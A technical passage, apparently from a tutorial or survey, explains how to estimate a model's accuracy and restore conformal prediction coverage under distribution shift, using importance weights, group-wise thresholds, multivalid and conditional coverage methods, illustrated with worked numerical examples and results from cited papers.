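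### Estimates without target labels

Often the developer has no target labels and has to rely on old test cases with estimated weights. *Mandoline* (Chen, Goel and colleagues, 2021) proposes estimating the weights from "slices", yes-or-no properties that a user thinks may have changed, such as whether an image is blurry. This avoids weighting on thousands of irrelevant features.

In one test, blurry photographs of faces made up 1% of the source data and 30% of the target data. A model that classified the faces as male or female was right on 97.5% of sharp images and 91% of blurry ones, so its accuracy fell from 97.4% on the source data to 95.6% on the target data. Mandoline's estimate of the target accuracy was off by 0.16 percentage points on average. Estimates that used weights from a classifier trained on image features were off by 0.53 points, and those from kernel mean matching were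 off by 1.76, no better than using no weights.

This was an easy case because a single slice captured the whole shift. In a harder one, Chen and colleagues estimated accuracy on HANS, a set of sentence pairs, using a different set with 1% of HANS mixed in. With one slice, the estimate was off by 16.9 points. Three more kinds of slice reduced the error to 5.9 points, and a slice based on the feature classifier's weights reduced it to 0.6. A user without target labels would not have known when to stop adding slices.

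In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) estimated the target error rate without using weights. Their method, average thresholded confidence, finds the confidence threshold at which the share of held-out cases below it equals the held-out error rate. The share of target cases below the same threshold is the estimated target error rate. On most of their datasets the estimates were off by less than 6 percentage points, and they were usually two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. When the target data contained subpopulations missing from the training data, the estimates from the better variant of the method were off by 7 to 18 points.

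The method can also fail when only the mix changes. Suppose the model's confidence falls below the threshold on 6% of routine cases and 28% of hard ones. On a test set that is half hard cases, the average is 17%, which matches the measured error rate. In the target population, the method estimates an error rate of 8.2% when the true rate is 6.6%, because the share of cases below the threshold does not match the error rate within each group. Garg and colleagues also proved that no method can estimate accuracy correctly under every kind of shift, since a covariate shift and a label shift that fit the same unlabelled data can imply different error rates.

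*Entropic Projection Alignment* (Amoukou, Albini and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer weighting method that is closer to Mandoline. It divides each feature and the model's output into ten ranges, then chooses the weights closest to equal that make the weighted share of test cases in each range match the target data. If the only change is in how common a subgroup is, and the error rate is constant within the subgroup and constant outside it, matching the subgroup's share is enough, as in post-stratification.

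The method was tested on US census data from different states and years, with error measured as the gap between the predicted probability and the true label. Where this error had risen by 24 to 34 points, the method's estimates were off by 5.5 points on average, compared with 16.7 points for estimates using weights from a classifier. That is a large improvement, but a developer would still have misjudged the rise in error by a noticeable amount.

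### When weighting makes the estimate worse

Bad weights can make an accuracy estimate worse than using no weights. Chen and colleagues estimated the accuracy of eight language models on one set of sentence pairs, MNLI, using labels from another. When they counted only whether a model recognised that one sentence follows from the other, the unweighted estimates were off by 3.0 points on average. Three standard methods that weighted on features were off by 3.3 to 3.7 points, while Mandoline was off by 1.6. With only eight models, the differences between the unweighted estimates and the three standard methods could be chance.

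The results of Amoukou and colleagues contain a clearer example. In one group of shifts, the model's error rose by at most 10.6 points, so an unweighted estimate could not have been off by more than that, but the estimate from kernel mean matching was off by 15.8 points on average.

Even well-estimated weights can mislead if the population has not changed. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) studied a model that predicts which customers will leave a music streaming service. They measured its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged customers who leave with the share of leavers whom the model flags. When they made inactive customers more common, weighting reduced the error in the estimated F1 score from 0.12 to 0.01. They then simulated a database fault that recorded zero activity for a random half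 of customers. This time, weighting increased the error from 0.09 to 0.16.

Both changes make inactivity look more common, so both give more weight to the inactive customers in the test data. Those customers really were inactive, and many of them left. After the database fault, however, many customers with zero recorded activity were still listening and had no plans to leave. The link between recorded activity and leaving had changed, which is a concept shift for the model.

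Leest and colleagues correct for this by introducing the same fault into the test data and weighting only on features that the fault did not affect. In a test where the activity data were one or two weeks out of date, the average error in the F1 score was 0.114 without correction, 0.170 with ordinary weighting and 0.085 with their method. The researchers simulated the faults and knew what they were, whereas a developer would first have to find them. In a separate demonstration, the method also failed to detect a sharp fall in performance during a week when the share of customers leaving nearly doubled.

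### Weighting calibration error

The same weights can correct any measure that is an average over cases, including expected calibration error. Within each confidence range, the developer computes the weighted average confidence, the weighted accuracy, and the gap between them. The developer then averages the gaps across ranges, weighting each gap by the total weight of the cases in its range.

In the earlier example, only 64% of the answers given at 80% confidence were right on a half-hard test set. Weighting easy questions by 1.8 and hard ones by 0.2 brings this accuracy back to 80%.

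Estimating calibration error takes more data than estimating an error rate because each confidence range contains only some of the cases. If 50 routine and 50 hard answers have 80% confidence, their weighted accuracy has a standard error of 4.7 points. Expected calibration error ignores the direction of each gap, so chance errors in different ranges add up instead of cancelling. With ranges of this size, even a perfectly calibrated model would seem to be off by nearly 4 points.

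## Reweighting calibration data to restore coverage

In the running example, a calibration set with the 90/10 mix gives a threshold of 2.72, and coverage drops to 76.5% if half the cases in deployment are hard. Weights can correct the threshold much as they correct an error rate. Mistakes in the weights can do more harm here, because the threshold determines which labels users see.

### Weighted conformal prediction, step by step

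*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) shows how to build the weights into the procedure. As before, the developer fits a model, chooses a score, and computes the score of the true label for each of the n calibration cases. The steps for a new input are then as follows.

1. Find the weight of each calibration case, and also the weight of the new case.
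2. Divide each weight by the sum of all n + 1 weights, so that the resulting shares add up to 1.
3. Place each calibration case's share at its score. Place the new case's share at infinity, because its true score is unknown.
4. Starting from the smallest score, add up the shares until the total reaches 1 − α. The score at which this happens is the threshold.
5. Keep every label whose score is at or below the threshold.

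If all the weights are equal, every share is 1 / (n + 1), and the threshold is the same as in ordinary split conformal prediction. The weights only need to be right up to a constant factor, which cancels in step 2.

Suppose the calibration set has 900 routine and 100 hard cases, and half of the target population is hard. The weights are 0.56 and 5, so each group has a total weight of 500. A new hard case puts 5 / 1,005 of the weight at infinity, or about 0.5%, and a new routine case puts only 0.06% there. The threshold is therefore slightly higher for hard cases, at about 5.07 compared with 4.95 if the calibration scores follow their distributions exactly. As the calibration set grows, both approach the solution of

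0.5 × e^(−t) + 0.5 × e^(−t/3) = 0.1,

which is 4.94.

| | Threshold | Coverage, routine | Coverage, hard | Coverage, 50/50 target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without weights | 2.72 | 93.4% | 59.6% | 76.5% |
| With weights | 4.94 | 99.3% | 80.7% | 90.0% |

Overall coverage is back at 90%, but the prediction sets still miss almost a fifth of hard cases. They cover routine cases more than 90% of the time, which makes up the difference. Weighting restores only marginal coverage, the average over all cases. Equal coverage in both groups would require a separate threshold for each.

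### Why exact weights restore coverage

If we shuffle the n calibration cases together with the new case and there is no shift, each of the n + 1 cases is equally likely to be the new one. The ordinary coverage guarantee follows from this.

With a shift, case i is the new one only if it came from the target population and all the others came from the calibration population. The probability of this is proportional to q(x_i) times the product of p(x_j) over the other cases. Since q(x_i) = w(x_i) × p(x_i), the probability is proportional to w(x_i) times the product of p(x_j) over all n + 1 cases. That product is the same whichever case is new, so the probability that case i is new is proportional to its weight. For example, in a batch of nine routine cases and one hard one, the routine cases have a total weight of 5 and the hard case has a weight of 5, so the probability that the hard case is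 the new one is 50%.

The new case's score is thus a random draw from the n + 1 scores, with the shares from step 2 as the probabilities. It is at or below their weighted 1 − α quantile with probability at least 1 − α. Setting the new score to infinity doesn't affect this result, because raising a score that is already above the quantile doesn't change the quantile.

Unweighted coverage exceeds the target by at most 1 / (n + 1) when there are no ties. Tibshirani and colleagues point out that weighted coverage has no such limit in general. A single case can hold a large share of the weight, so the total in step 4 can jump from well below 1 − α to well above it.

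The same argument works for label shift, where each label's weight is its target share divided by its calibration share. The new case's label is unknown, so the developer tries each candidate label in turn and gives the case that label's weight. If a disease rises from 10% to 15% of patients, "disease" has a weight of 1.5 and "no disease" a weight of 0.94, so the threshold is slightly higher for "disease".

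### The airfoil experiment

Tibshirani and colleagues tested their method on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections, with five features such as sound frequency and wing angle. They fitted a linear regression to a quarter of the data, used another quarter for calibration, and tested on the rest. The score was the distance between the predicted and actual noise levels, so each prediction set was an interval. To create a covariate shift, they resampled the test data so that two of the features were distributed differently. They repeated this for 5,000 random splits, with a target coverage of 90%.

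| Test data | Weights | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Not shifted | None | 90.2% |
| Shifted | None | 82.2% |
| Shifted | True weights | 90.8% |
| Shifted | Estimated by logistic regression | 91.0% |
| Shifted | Estimated by a random forest | 91.0% |

Estimated weights worked as well as the true ones, but the test was easy because there were only five features and the shift had exactly the mathematical form that logistic regression assumes. The random forest, a more flexible classifier, did not have that advantage. In about 2% of cases it gave a 100% probability that an input came from the shifted data, which implies an infinite weight, so the researchers limited its probabilities to between 1% and 99%. Some of its intervals were still much longer than those from logistic regression.

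Weighting also made coverage vary more from one split to the next. Ordinary conformal prediction on unshifted data, with only as many calibration cases as the weighted set's effective sample size, had coverage that varied by almost the same amount. The smaller effective sample therefore explains the extra variation.

### Group weights

When the groups are recorded, Bhattacharyya and Barber use a simpler version. If group k makes up a share q_k of the target population and has n_k calibration cases, each of those cases gets a weight of q_k / n_k. In the example, this is 0.5 / 900 for routine cases and 0.5 / 100 for hard ones. These weights add up to 1, with no weight at infinity, so every new case gets the same threshold, and the developer doesn't need to know which group a new case belongs to.

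Leaving out the weight at infinity can cost a little coverage. The guarantee becomes

coverage ≥ 1 − α − largest q_k / n_k,

which is 89.5% in the example. A slightly more conservative version guarantees the full 90%.

The loss can reach this size when a group is tiny. Bhattacharyya and Barber construct a worst case in which the threshold always falls among the scores of the smallest group. With five equally common groups, a coverage target of 80% and a single calibration case in the smallest group, their formula gives only 70%, however many cases the other groups have. They expect the average group size to matter more than the smallest in typical problems.

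The developer can also estimate the target shares by counting the groups in m unlabelled target cases. This lowers the guarantee by at most a further 1 / (m + 1), or 0.5 percentage points for 200 cases. The bound applies to the average over possible samples, where overestimates and underestimates partly cancel. The shares estimated from any one sample may still be far off, and coverage will fall if the estimated share of hard cases is too low.

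### The price of wrong weights

Bhattacharyya and Barber compare their guarantee with an earlier one by Lihua Lei and Emmanuel Candès, which applies to any weights that the developer estimates on separate data. If the true and estimated weights both average 1 over the calibration population, coverage falls short of the target by at most

½ × average of |estimated weight − true weight|.

Suppose the developer thinks that 40% of the target population is hard when the true share is 50%. The estimated weights are then 0.67 and 4 instead of 0.56 and 5. Their average error is 0.9 × 0.11 + 0.1 × 1, or 0.2, so the bound allows coverage to fall by 10 points, to 80%. In fact, the threshold drops to 4.39 and coverage falls only to 87.8%. The loss is about 2.2 points because the two groups' coverage differs by 22 points at that threshold and the developer's estimate of the hard share is off by 10 points.

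The general bound also overstates the coverage lost to errors in counting the cases in each group. In the running example, if the developer estimates the calibration shares from a separate sample of 1,000 cases, the general bound allows for an average loss of about 2.1 points, compared with 0.5 for the group bound. The gap is wider with many groups. With only ten calibration cases per group, the group bound approaches the target as the number of groups grows, but the general bound stays below it however many groups there are.

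The group version does better because it takes its counts from the calibration set itself, so its weights correct for chance variation in group sizes. Suppose a source with 10% hard cases yields a calibration set with 120 hard cases instead of the expected 100. With the true weight of 5 for each, hard cases would make up 55% of the total weight. With q_k / n_k, each hard case gets less weight, and the group makes up exactly the target 50%.

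Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, explains more generally why wrong weights are often less harmful than the bound suggests. Only weight errors related to the score affect coverage. If a classifier gives too much weight to X-rays from one hospital, but scores have the same distribution at every hospital, the threshold stays right on average.

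In a simulation with five features, Pournaderi estimated weights by logistic regression from samples of 250 to 4,000 cases. The general bound on coverage loss was 2.0 to 5.8 points, but the weighting errors could lower coverage by at most about 0.2 to 0.5 points. A cruder method, which estimates the two densities separately, produced weights with much larger errors. The general bound for these weights was 19 points, but their errors could lower coverage by at most 0.3 points. The largest of these weights was about 36, compared with a true maximum of 4.07, and large weights make coverage vary more between calibration sets.

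A doubly robust version offers some protection against wrong weights. For each possible threshold, the developer estimates the miss rate in the target population using the doubly robust formula from the previous section, with misses as the losses, then picks the lowest threshold with an estimate of at most α. At a threshold of 4.94, the true miss rate in the example is 10%. If the developer again puts the hard share at 40%, weighting alone gives an estimate of 8.1%. Using only guessed miss rates, with 15% instead of 19.3% for hard cases, gives 7.9%. Combining the two gives 9.6%. As Pournaderi notes, the guarantees for such methods hold only in the limit of large samples, whereas the guarantee for weighted conformal prediction with exact weights holds at any sample size.

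### When a classifier guesses the group

Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, consider a developer who has group labels for the calibration data but not for the target cases. They train a classifier that gives each input a probability of belonging to each group, then use these probabilities in place of the target shares. The threshold is the smallest t for which

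sum over groups of (probability of group k × number of its calibration scores at or below t / (n_k + 1)) ≥ 1 − α.

In the first method, each new case has its own probabilities and therefore its own threshold. In the second, the developer averages the probabilities over a batch of target cases and uses one threshold for all of them.

The researchers tested both methods on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, using broad object categories as the groups. They created 100 target populations, each a random and very uneven mix of these categories. The table shows average coverage for one image model, with the standard deviation across the 100 mixes. The target was 90%.

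| Method | 26 small groups | 15 larger groups |
|---|---|---|
| No weights | 90.5% ± 2.6 | 90.2% ± 2.4 |
| True target mix | 91.2% ± 0.6 | 90.1% ± 0.3 |
| Classifier, a threshold per case | 91.0% ± 0.9 | 90.0% ± 0.5 |
| Classifier, a threshold per batch | 91.2% ± 0.6 | 90.1% ± 0.3 |

Average coverage was close to the target even without weights, because some mixes were harder than the calibration data and others easier. Weighting reduced the spread by a factor of three to eight. The weighted methods covered slightly too much when the groups were small, because the "+ 1" in the formula matters more with only about 75 calibration images per group. With milder shifts and 26 groups, the spread without weights was only 1.1 points, so there was less to gain. Each result is an average over 15 random calibration sets, which hides most of the variation a developer with a single set would face.

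Wang and colleagues prove that both methods reach the target coverage under assumptions about the classifier that they describe as mild. For the second method, the classifier must be "multiaccurate", meaning that its average probability for each group equals the group's true share in every possible target population. One possible population contains only hard cases. The average probability of "hard" must be 100% there, so the classifier has to be certain that every hard case is hard. By the same argument, it has to be certain that every routine case is routine, so the assumption amounts to requiring a classifier that never makes a mistake.

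Using an ordinary classifier can push coverage above or below the target. The classifier described earlier flags 80% of hard cases and 10% of routine ones, and its probabilities are correct for a 50/50 mix. In a population with 10% hard cases, its average probability of "hard" is 30%, so the threshold is too high and coverage is 95.2%. In a population with 90% hard cases, the average is 70% and coverage is 87.2%. The developer can avoid this by first estimating the true shares, with a confusion matrix or by maximum likelihood, and then applying group weights.

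With a threshold for each case, the proof also assumes that a new hard case is exchangeable with all the hard calibration cases, even after the classifier has examined it. Suppose the most blurred X-rays are both the easiest to recognise as hard and the hardest to diagnose. The classifier correctly gives them a 100% probability of being hard, but their scores are higher than those of hard cases in general, so a threshold based on all hard cases covers too few of them. Over-coverage elsewhere may make up for this, but the theorem's assumptions don't guarantee it.

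The good results on ImageNet are therefore stronger evidence about groups that a classifier can recognise reliably, such as broad categories of object, than about groups that are hard to identify from the input.

A third method needs no group labels. It keeps the calibration cases most similar to the new one, typically the top 5% or 10%, and gives more weight to the closest. On ImageNet it reduced the spread in coverage compared with no weights, but by less than the other two methods. It does not guarantee coverage. One setting controls a trade-off between average coverage and the spread, and in one set of experiments the researchers chose that setting separately for each model, score and coverage level. A developer without target labels would find that difficult.

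Wang and colleagues also used this third method to detect false answers from the language model LLaMA-3-8B. The calibration set came from 1,638 questions, half of them trivia and half school mathematics. The method sets a threshold on the model's uncertainty to flag a chosen share of the false answers. Across 100 mixes of the two kinds of question, the share it flagged was close to the chosen share on average with or without weights, but it varied less with weights. The researchers show this result only as a graph. The test is also simple, since trivia and mathematics questions are easy to tell apart.

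### Thin overlap

Weighting can produce prediction sets that contain every label. In the version by Tibshirani and colleagues, this happens when the new case's share of the total weight, which the method assigns to an infinite score, is larger than α. For example, if 18 routine and 2 hard calibration cases have weights that add up to 20, a new hard case with a weight of 5 has 5 / 25, or 20%, of the total. This exceeds the α of 10% for 90% coverage, so the threshold is infinite. With 1,000 calibration cases the share is only 0.5%, but an input unlike almost anything in the calibration data can have a weight large enough to cause the same problem.

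When groups are recorded, the share of any group with no calibration cases is assigned to an infinite score. Suppose 8% of the target population comes from such a group and the rest is routine. To reach 90% coverage overall, the prediction sets must cover 97.8% of the routine cases, which raises the threshold to 3.83. If the missing group makes up more than 10%, covering every routine case would not be enough, and the threshold is infinite. Bhattacharyya and Barber prove that in this case, when the labels are numbers, any method that guarantees coverage whatever the missing group looks like must give intervals of infinite average length.

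One response is to make no claim about cases that the calibration data don't support. *KMM-CP* (Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun, 2026) starts from kernel mean matching, which caps the weights. It gives each target case a score between 0 and 1, chosen together with the calibration weights so that the weighted calibration data match the selected part of the target data. The average score has to stay above a minimum, or the method could match the data by selecting almost nothing. The method then drops the target cases with low scores and recomputes the calibration weights for the rest.

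In tests on predicting molecular properties, they report that their approach reduced the gap between actual and intended coverage by more than half compared with existing methods. In the selective version, the result applies only to the cases that remain. If a developer keeps 80% of the target cases and covers 90% of those, overall coverage could be anywhere from 72% to 92%, depending on how many of the dropped cases the model gets right. The dropped cases need other treatment, such as human review.

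Laghuvarapu and colleagues also derive a bound on the coverage error. One part depends on how well the weighted calibration data match the target data, and another is proportional to 1 / √(effective sample size). The bound helps explain the trade-off between matching the data closely and keeping the weights even, but its constants are too large for practical use. With an effective sample size of 360 and 95% confidence, the sample-size part alone allows an error of 33 percentage points.

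Another response is to clip the largest weights and compensate for the bias. In the running example, capping the weights at 3, as before, leaves hard cases with 37.5% of the weight, which lowers the threshold to 4.25 and coverage to 87.2%. To guarantee coverage despite clipping, Pournaderi subtracts from α the total variation distance between the true target population and the one implied by the clipped weights. Here that distance is 12.5 percentage points, which is more than α, so only a prediction set containing every label would have the guarantee.

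Clipping lowers coverage only slightly when the large weights affect a small part of the target population. Pournaderi describes a subgroup that makes up 0.05% of the calibration data and about 1% of the target population, so its members have weights of about 21. Capping every weight at 1 lowers coverage by about one percentage point, so the developer who wants at most 5% misses has to aim for 4%. This can be worthwhile when there are only a few thousand calibration cases, because the subgroup would contribute just one or two of them.

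### Coverage for the calibration set at hand

Even with exact weights, the 90% guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets that the developer might have drawn. Weighting makes the coverage of a single set less predictable. For a large calibration set of m cases, Pournaderi shows that the variance of coverage is about

[α² × (average weight) + (1 − 2α) × (average of weight × miss)] / m,

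where both averages are over the target population and a miss counts as 1. In the running example, with 1,000 calibration cases from a source that is 10% hard, the two averages are 2.78 and 0.48, and the standard deviation is 2.0 percentage points. Coverage will usually be between 86% and 94%, and it will be below 90% for about half of all calibration sets.

With a representative calibration set of the same size, coverage would have a standard deviation of 0.95 points. The usual formula gives the 1,000 weighted cases an effective sample size of 360, but they set this threshold only about as precisely as 220 representative cases would. This is because almost all the misses are hard cases, and the calibration set has only about 100 hard cases.

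A developer who wants to be confident about the coverage from one particular calibration set can aim for higher coverage. Pournaderi derives a margin that ensures at least 1 − α coverage for a chosen share of calibration sets, if the weights are exact. For 95% of sets in the example, the margin is 5.4 points, so the developer would aim for 95.4% coverage, which raises the threshold from 4.94 to 7.2. If the score is the negative logarithm of the model's probability, the prediction sets would include labels with a probability as low as 0.07%, instead of 0.7%. With 10,000 calibration cases, the margin would be only 1.6 points.

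About half of the 5.4 points is needed only for a strict guarantee. If the developer trusts the approximate variance formula, aiming for about 93% is enough. Experiments with artificial shifts in four real datasets also suggest that the strict margin is cautious. Without a margin, coverage fell short for 48% to 53% of calibration sets. With a slightly tighter version of the margin, it fell short for at most 0.1%, although the method allows 5%. The intervals were 9% to 78% wider than without a margin.

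Rejection sampling is an alternative that avoids weighted scores. The developer keeps each calibration case with a probability equal to its weight divided by the largest weight. In the example, this keeps all 100 hard cases and about a ninth of the 900 routine ones, leaving about 200 cases with the target's 50/50 mix. The developer can then use ordinary methods on these cases. But this discards about 80% of the data, and two analysts with the same data will get different thresholds because the sampling is random.

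Which method gives narrower intervals depends on the weights and the sample size. Rejection sampling with clipped weights did best on the four real datasets. In Pournaderi's simulations of rare cases with very large weights, it also did well with 2,000 calibration cases, but the weighted threshold was usually better with 20,000.

### Weighted risk control

Coverage measures only whether a prediction set is right or wrong. Risk control extends the idea to any loss that shrinks as the set grows. For a patient with several illnesses, for example, the loss could be the share of those illnesses missing from the set. In the language-model experiment by Wang and colleagues, the loss was the share of false answers that went unflagged.

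The weights used for error rates also apply here. Pournaderi compares his method with a weighted risk-control procedure by Almeida and colleagues. Almeida's procedure starts from a very high threshold and lowers it in steps, testing at each step whether the calibration data give strong enough evidence that the target loss is at most α. It stops at the first threshold that fails and uses the last one that passed. Like the margin above, this protects against an unlucky calibration set.

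In Pournaderi's simulations with rare large weights, one version of this risk-control procedure, with misses as the loss, gave intervals 4% to 44% wider than the weighted threshold with a margin did. Pournaderi did not test the version that Almeida and colleagues prefer, so the comparison may be unfair to their procedure. Risk control also works for losses that a coverage guarantee can't express.

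### Large samples and estimated weights

Quadrupling the number of calibration cases normally halves the typical error in coverage. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) proves that for weighted thresholds this holds only if the average weight over the target population is finite. The largest possible weight doesn't matter. The average is always finite with a fixed set of groups that all appear in the calibration data, but it may not be with continuous inputs. For example, if an input is normally distributed with the same mean in both populations, the average weight is infinite once the target variance is at least twice the calibration variance. At three times the variance, and under some further conditions, halving the error takes roughly eight times as many cases.

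The paper also examines weights that the developer estimates from the calibration inputs. These can make coverage less variable than the true weights would, for the same reason that q_k / n_k does better than the true weight when a sample happens to contain 120 hard cases. To measure the variation, a developer can resample the data many times, re-estimating the weights and recomputing the threshold each time. Keeping the original weights fixed gives the wrong answer. These results apply to large samples and to weights from simple parametric models, such as logistic regression, and they assume a good model for the weights. If the model is not good, coverage will settle at the level implied by the wrong weights as the amount of data grows.

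## Coverage when the future mix is unknown

Group weights restore coverage only for a mix that the developer knows or can estimate. Before release, the developer may have no target cases to count, and the mix may keep changing afterwards. A developer can prepare for this by making coverage hold within every group instead of only on average.

### A threshold for each group

Marginal coverage is an average over the groups, so if coverage is at least 90% in every group, so is the average, whatever the groups' shares are. The simplest way to get 90% coverage in every group is to run split conformal prediction separately on each group's calibration cases, a method that Vladimir Vovk and colleagues called Mondrian in 2003. In the running example, this gives a threshold of 2.30 for routine cases and 6.91 for hard ones.

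Each group needs at least nine calibration cases for a finite threshold, and many more for a precise one. With 100 hard calibration cases, coverage of the hard group has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. The protection also doesn't extend to groups with no calibration cases or to changes within a group.

If the developer can't tell which group a new case belongs to, the only single threshold that is safe at every mix is 6.91. Knowing an upper limit on the share of hard cases helps, because coverage falls steadily as that share rises. If the share will be at most 30%, the developer only has to find the threshold for a mix with exactly 30% hard cases.

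| What the developer knows | Threshold | Coverage, routine | Coverage, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group of each new case | 2.30 or 6.91 | 90% | 90% |
| Neither the group nor the mix | 6.91 | 99.9% | 90% |
| The hard share is at most 30% | 3.80 | 97.8% | 71.9% |

If the score is the negative logarithm of the model's probability, a set can contain at most 10 labels at a threshold of 2.30, 44 at 3.80 and 1,000 at 6.91. The threshold of 3.80 keeps sets small by giving up coverage of the hard group, so it preserves only average coverage.

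An imperfect classifier can help when the group is unknown. The earlier classifier flags 80% of hard cases and 10% of routine ones. If scores within each group don't depend on the flag, thresholds of 8.5 for flagged cases and 4 for the others cover 90% of hard cases and 98% of routine ones at any mix. Most routine cases then get sets of at most 54 labels instead of 1,000, but flagged cases can get larger sets than before.

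### Overlapping groups

Separate calibration requires every case to belong to exactly one group, but a patient can be a woman, over 65 and a smoker. Calibrating every combination separately soon leaves too few cases in each. A developer could instead compute a threshold for each group and give every patient the highest one that applies, but many groups would then have higher coverage than necessary.

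Jung, Noarov and colleagues (2022), in *Batch Multivalid Conformal Prediction*, set each case's threshold by adding one number for every group it belongs to. They choose the numbers by quantile regression, which minimises the "pinball loss". For 90% coverage, this loss is 0.9 times the distance between a score and its threshold when the score is above, and 0.1 times the distance when it is below. Raising the threshold slightly reduces the loss by 0.9 per unit for each score above it and increases the loss by 0.1 per unit for each score below, so the total is lowest when 10% of scores are above. The same 10% must hold within every group, because changing a group's number moves only its members' thresholds.

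A method can achieve coverage within every group and still be useless. For example, a method that returned every label for a random 90% of cases and no labels for the rest would cover 90% of every group. Jung and colleagues therefore define multivalid coverage, which must also hold among the members of a group who have the same threshold. Their algorithm achieves this by repeatedly correcting the thresholds.

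1. Round all thresholds to a fixed grid of values.
2. For each group and each value on the grid, measure coverage among the calibration cases that have both.
3. Find the combination with the largest squared coverage error times its share of the cases, and shift the threshold of those cases to correct it.
4. Repeat until all the errors are within a chosen tolerance.

The process ends because each repair lowers the pinball loss. The guarantee is weaker for rare combinations, since the coverage error is at most the square root of the ratio of the tolerance to the combination's share. With a tolerance of 0.0001, the limit is about 3 percentage points for a combination that makes up 10% of cases and 10 percentage points for one that makes up 1%.

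In a simulation with 20 overlapping groups and 15,000 calibration cases, both of the paper's methods kept coverage within about one percentage point of 90% in every group. Giving each case the highest threshold among its groups covered nearly all groups too often. On California census data, where the task was to predict income and the groups were defined by race and sex, that approach also produced much larger prediction sets.

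### Coverage over a class of shifts

Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, treat group coverage as a special case of coverage under covariate shift. A shift multiplies the frequency of each input x by a non-negative function f(x). Coverage holds under that shift if

average of f(x) × (1 if the set contains the true label, otherwise 0, minus 0.9) = 0.

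If this held for every f, coverage would be 90% for every individual input. No method can guarantee that from a finite sample without making assumptions or producing uselessly large sets. Gibbs and colleagues require it only for a chosen class of functions. A constant f gives marginal coverage, and an f that is 1 inside a group and 0 outside gives coverage in that group.

Gibbs and colleagues also use quantile regression. Plain regression fits the thresholds only to the calibration cases, so the new case's score tends to exceed its threshold slightly too often. They therefore add the new case to the data, with the score of a candidate label, before fitting, and keep the label if its score is at or below the fitted threshold. The new case is now exchangeable with the others, so the balance that the regression enforces across all n + 1 cases holds on average for the new one too. The computation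 is manageable because the main fit happens once and each new case needs only an update.

For any list of groups, overlapping or not, coverage in each group is at least 90%. If the scores are continuous, it exceeds 90% by at most

number of groups / ((n + 1) × the group's share).

With 1,000 calibration cases, two groups and a group share of 10%, coverage can exceed 90% by at most 2 points. With 20 groups the limit is 20 points, which has no effect because coverage can't exceed 100%. Protecting many small groups can therefore make prediction sets unnecessarily large unless the calibration set is also large. A randomised version gives exactly 90% coverage, but two runs on the same case can give different sets.

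In simulations, Gibbs and colleagues found that the coverage of plain quantile regression fell noticeably below the target when the number of fitted terms was 5% or 10% of the number of calibration cases. The ratio was only about 0.1% in the simulation by Jung and colleagues, which helps explain their better results. The guarantee from Gibbs and colleagues is an average over calibration sets, while the one from Jung and colleagues holds with high probability for the particular set used but approaches the target more slowly as data accumulate.

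The functions can also describe something other than group membership. Gibbs and colleagues predicted violent crime rates in US communities using 650 calibration cases, and chose functions proportional to the percentages of Black, white, Hispanic and Asian residents. Over 200 random splits, their method reached the target coverage under reweighting by each percentage, whereas ordinary conformal prediction reached it only without reweighting. They also estimated coverage for shifts outside the guarantee, and found that their intervals covered communities with older residents too rarely and high-income communities too often.

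Ensuring coverage for each of several overlapping groups doesn't protect against every mix of them. Suppose men and women, and people over and under 65, form four equally large combinations. If coverage is 80% for older women and younger men and 100% for the other two combinations, it is 90% for women, men, older people and younger people. A shift towards older women would still lower overall coverage. To protect against that shift, the developer would have to add older women to the list of groups.

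*Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends this approach to groups defined by labels as well as inputs, and to partial group membership. Its method needs only one regression for all new cases.

### Learning the groups from the scores

Often nobody has recorded the groups that matter. Clustering can reveal some hidden groups, or a developer can model how scores vary with the input without using groups. Zhong, Tai and colleagues (2026) do this with a neural network in *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability*.

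1. On training data, learn a small number of score distributions shared by all cases, and a network that gives each input its own mix of them. The network averages over several random draws of a hidden variable, which is why they call the grouping stochastic.
2. Convert each calibration score to a percentile of the distribution predicted for its input.
3. Run split conformal prediction on the percentiles instead of the scores.

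In the running example, the 90th percentile score is 2.30 for routine cases and 6.91 for hard ones. If the network learned both distributions perfectly, one threshold on the percentile scale would give the same sets as separate thresholds for the two groups.

Zhong and colleagues prove that marginal coverage holds however badly the network learns, provided the cases are exchangeable. Coverage in a group can fall below 90% by at most the largest gap between the group's distribution of percentiles and the overall one. If the network learned nothing and gave every input the same distribution, that gap would be 34.6 points for the hard group, so the group's coverage could be as low as 55.4%. Its actual coverage without separate thresholds is 59.6%. The developer can't calculate the gap for a group without knowing which cases belong to it.

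The researchers compared the method with ordinary conformal prediction and six other methods. The gap in this table is the average distance between a group's coverage and 90%, in percentage points.

| Data | Gap, ordinary | Gap, stochastic grouping | Set size, ordinary | Set size, stochastic grouping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated diagnoses | 14.5 | 4.2 | 2.31 | 2.23 |
| Nursery school applications | 20.4 | 11.8 | 2.17 | 1.09 |
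| Hospital records | 27.1 | 0.8 | 1.23 | 1.11 |
| Breast tissue images | 15.7 | 6.2 | 2.89 | 2.22 |

Coverage became more even and the sets became smaller, which is possible because hard cases no longer inflate the threshold for easy ones. But a group with 100% coverage is only 10 points from the 90% target, so an average gap of 11.8 points on the nursery data means some groups were well below 90%. The researchers also split each dataset at random, so they didn't test the method on a changed mix. Similar coverage across the recorded groups suggests that the method would work on one, but there is no guarantee.

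### Worst cases within a ball of distributions

A developer who can't list the groups can instead limit how far the target population may move. Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, consider every distribution within a chosen distance ρ of the calibration data, a set that statisticians call a ball. One of the distances they use is the chi-squared divergence, which for a change in the group mix is

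ρ = ½ × sum of (new share − old share)² / old share.

Moving from 10% to 50% hard cases gives a distance of 0.89. If a threshold covers a share β of the calibration population, the lowest coverage anywhere in the ball is

β − √(2ρ × β × (1 − β)).

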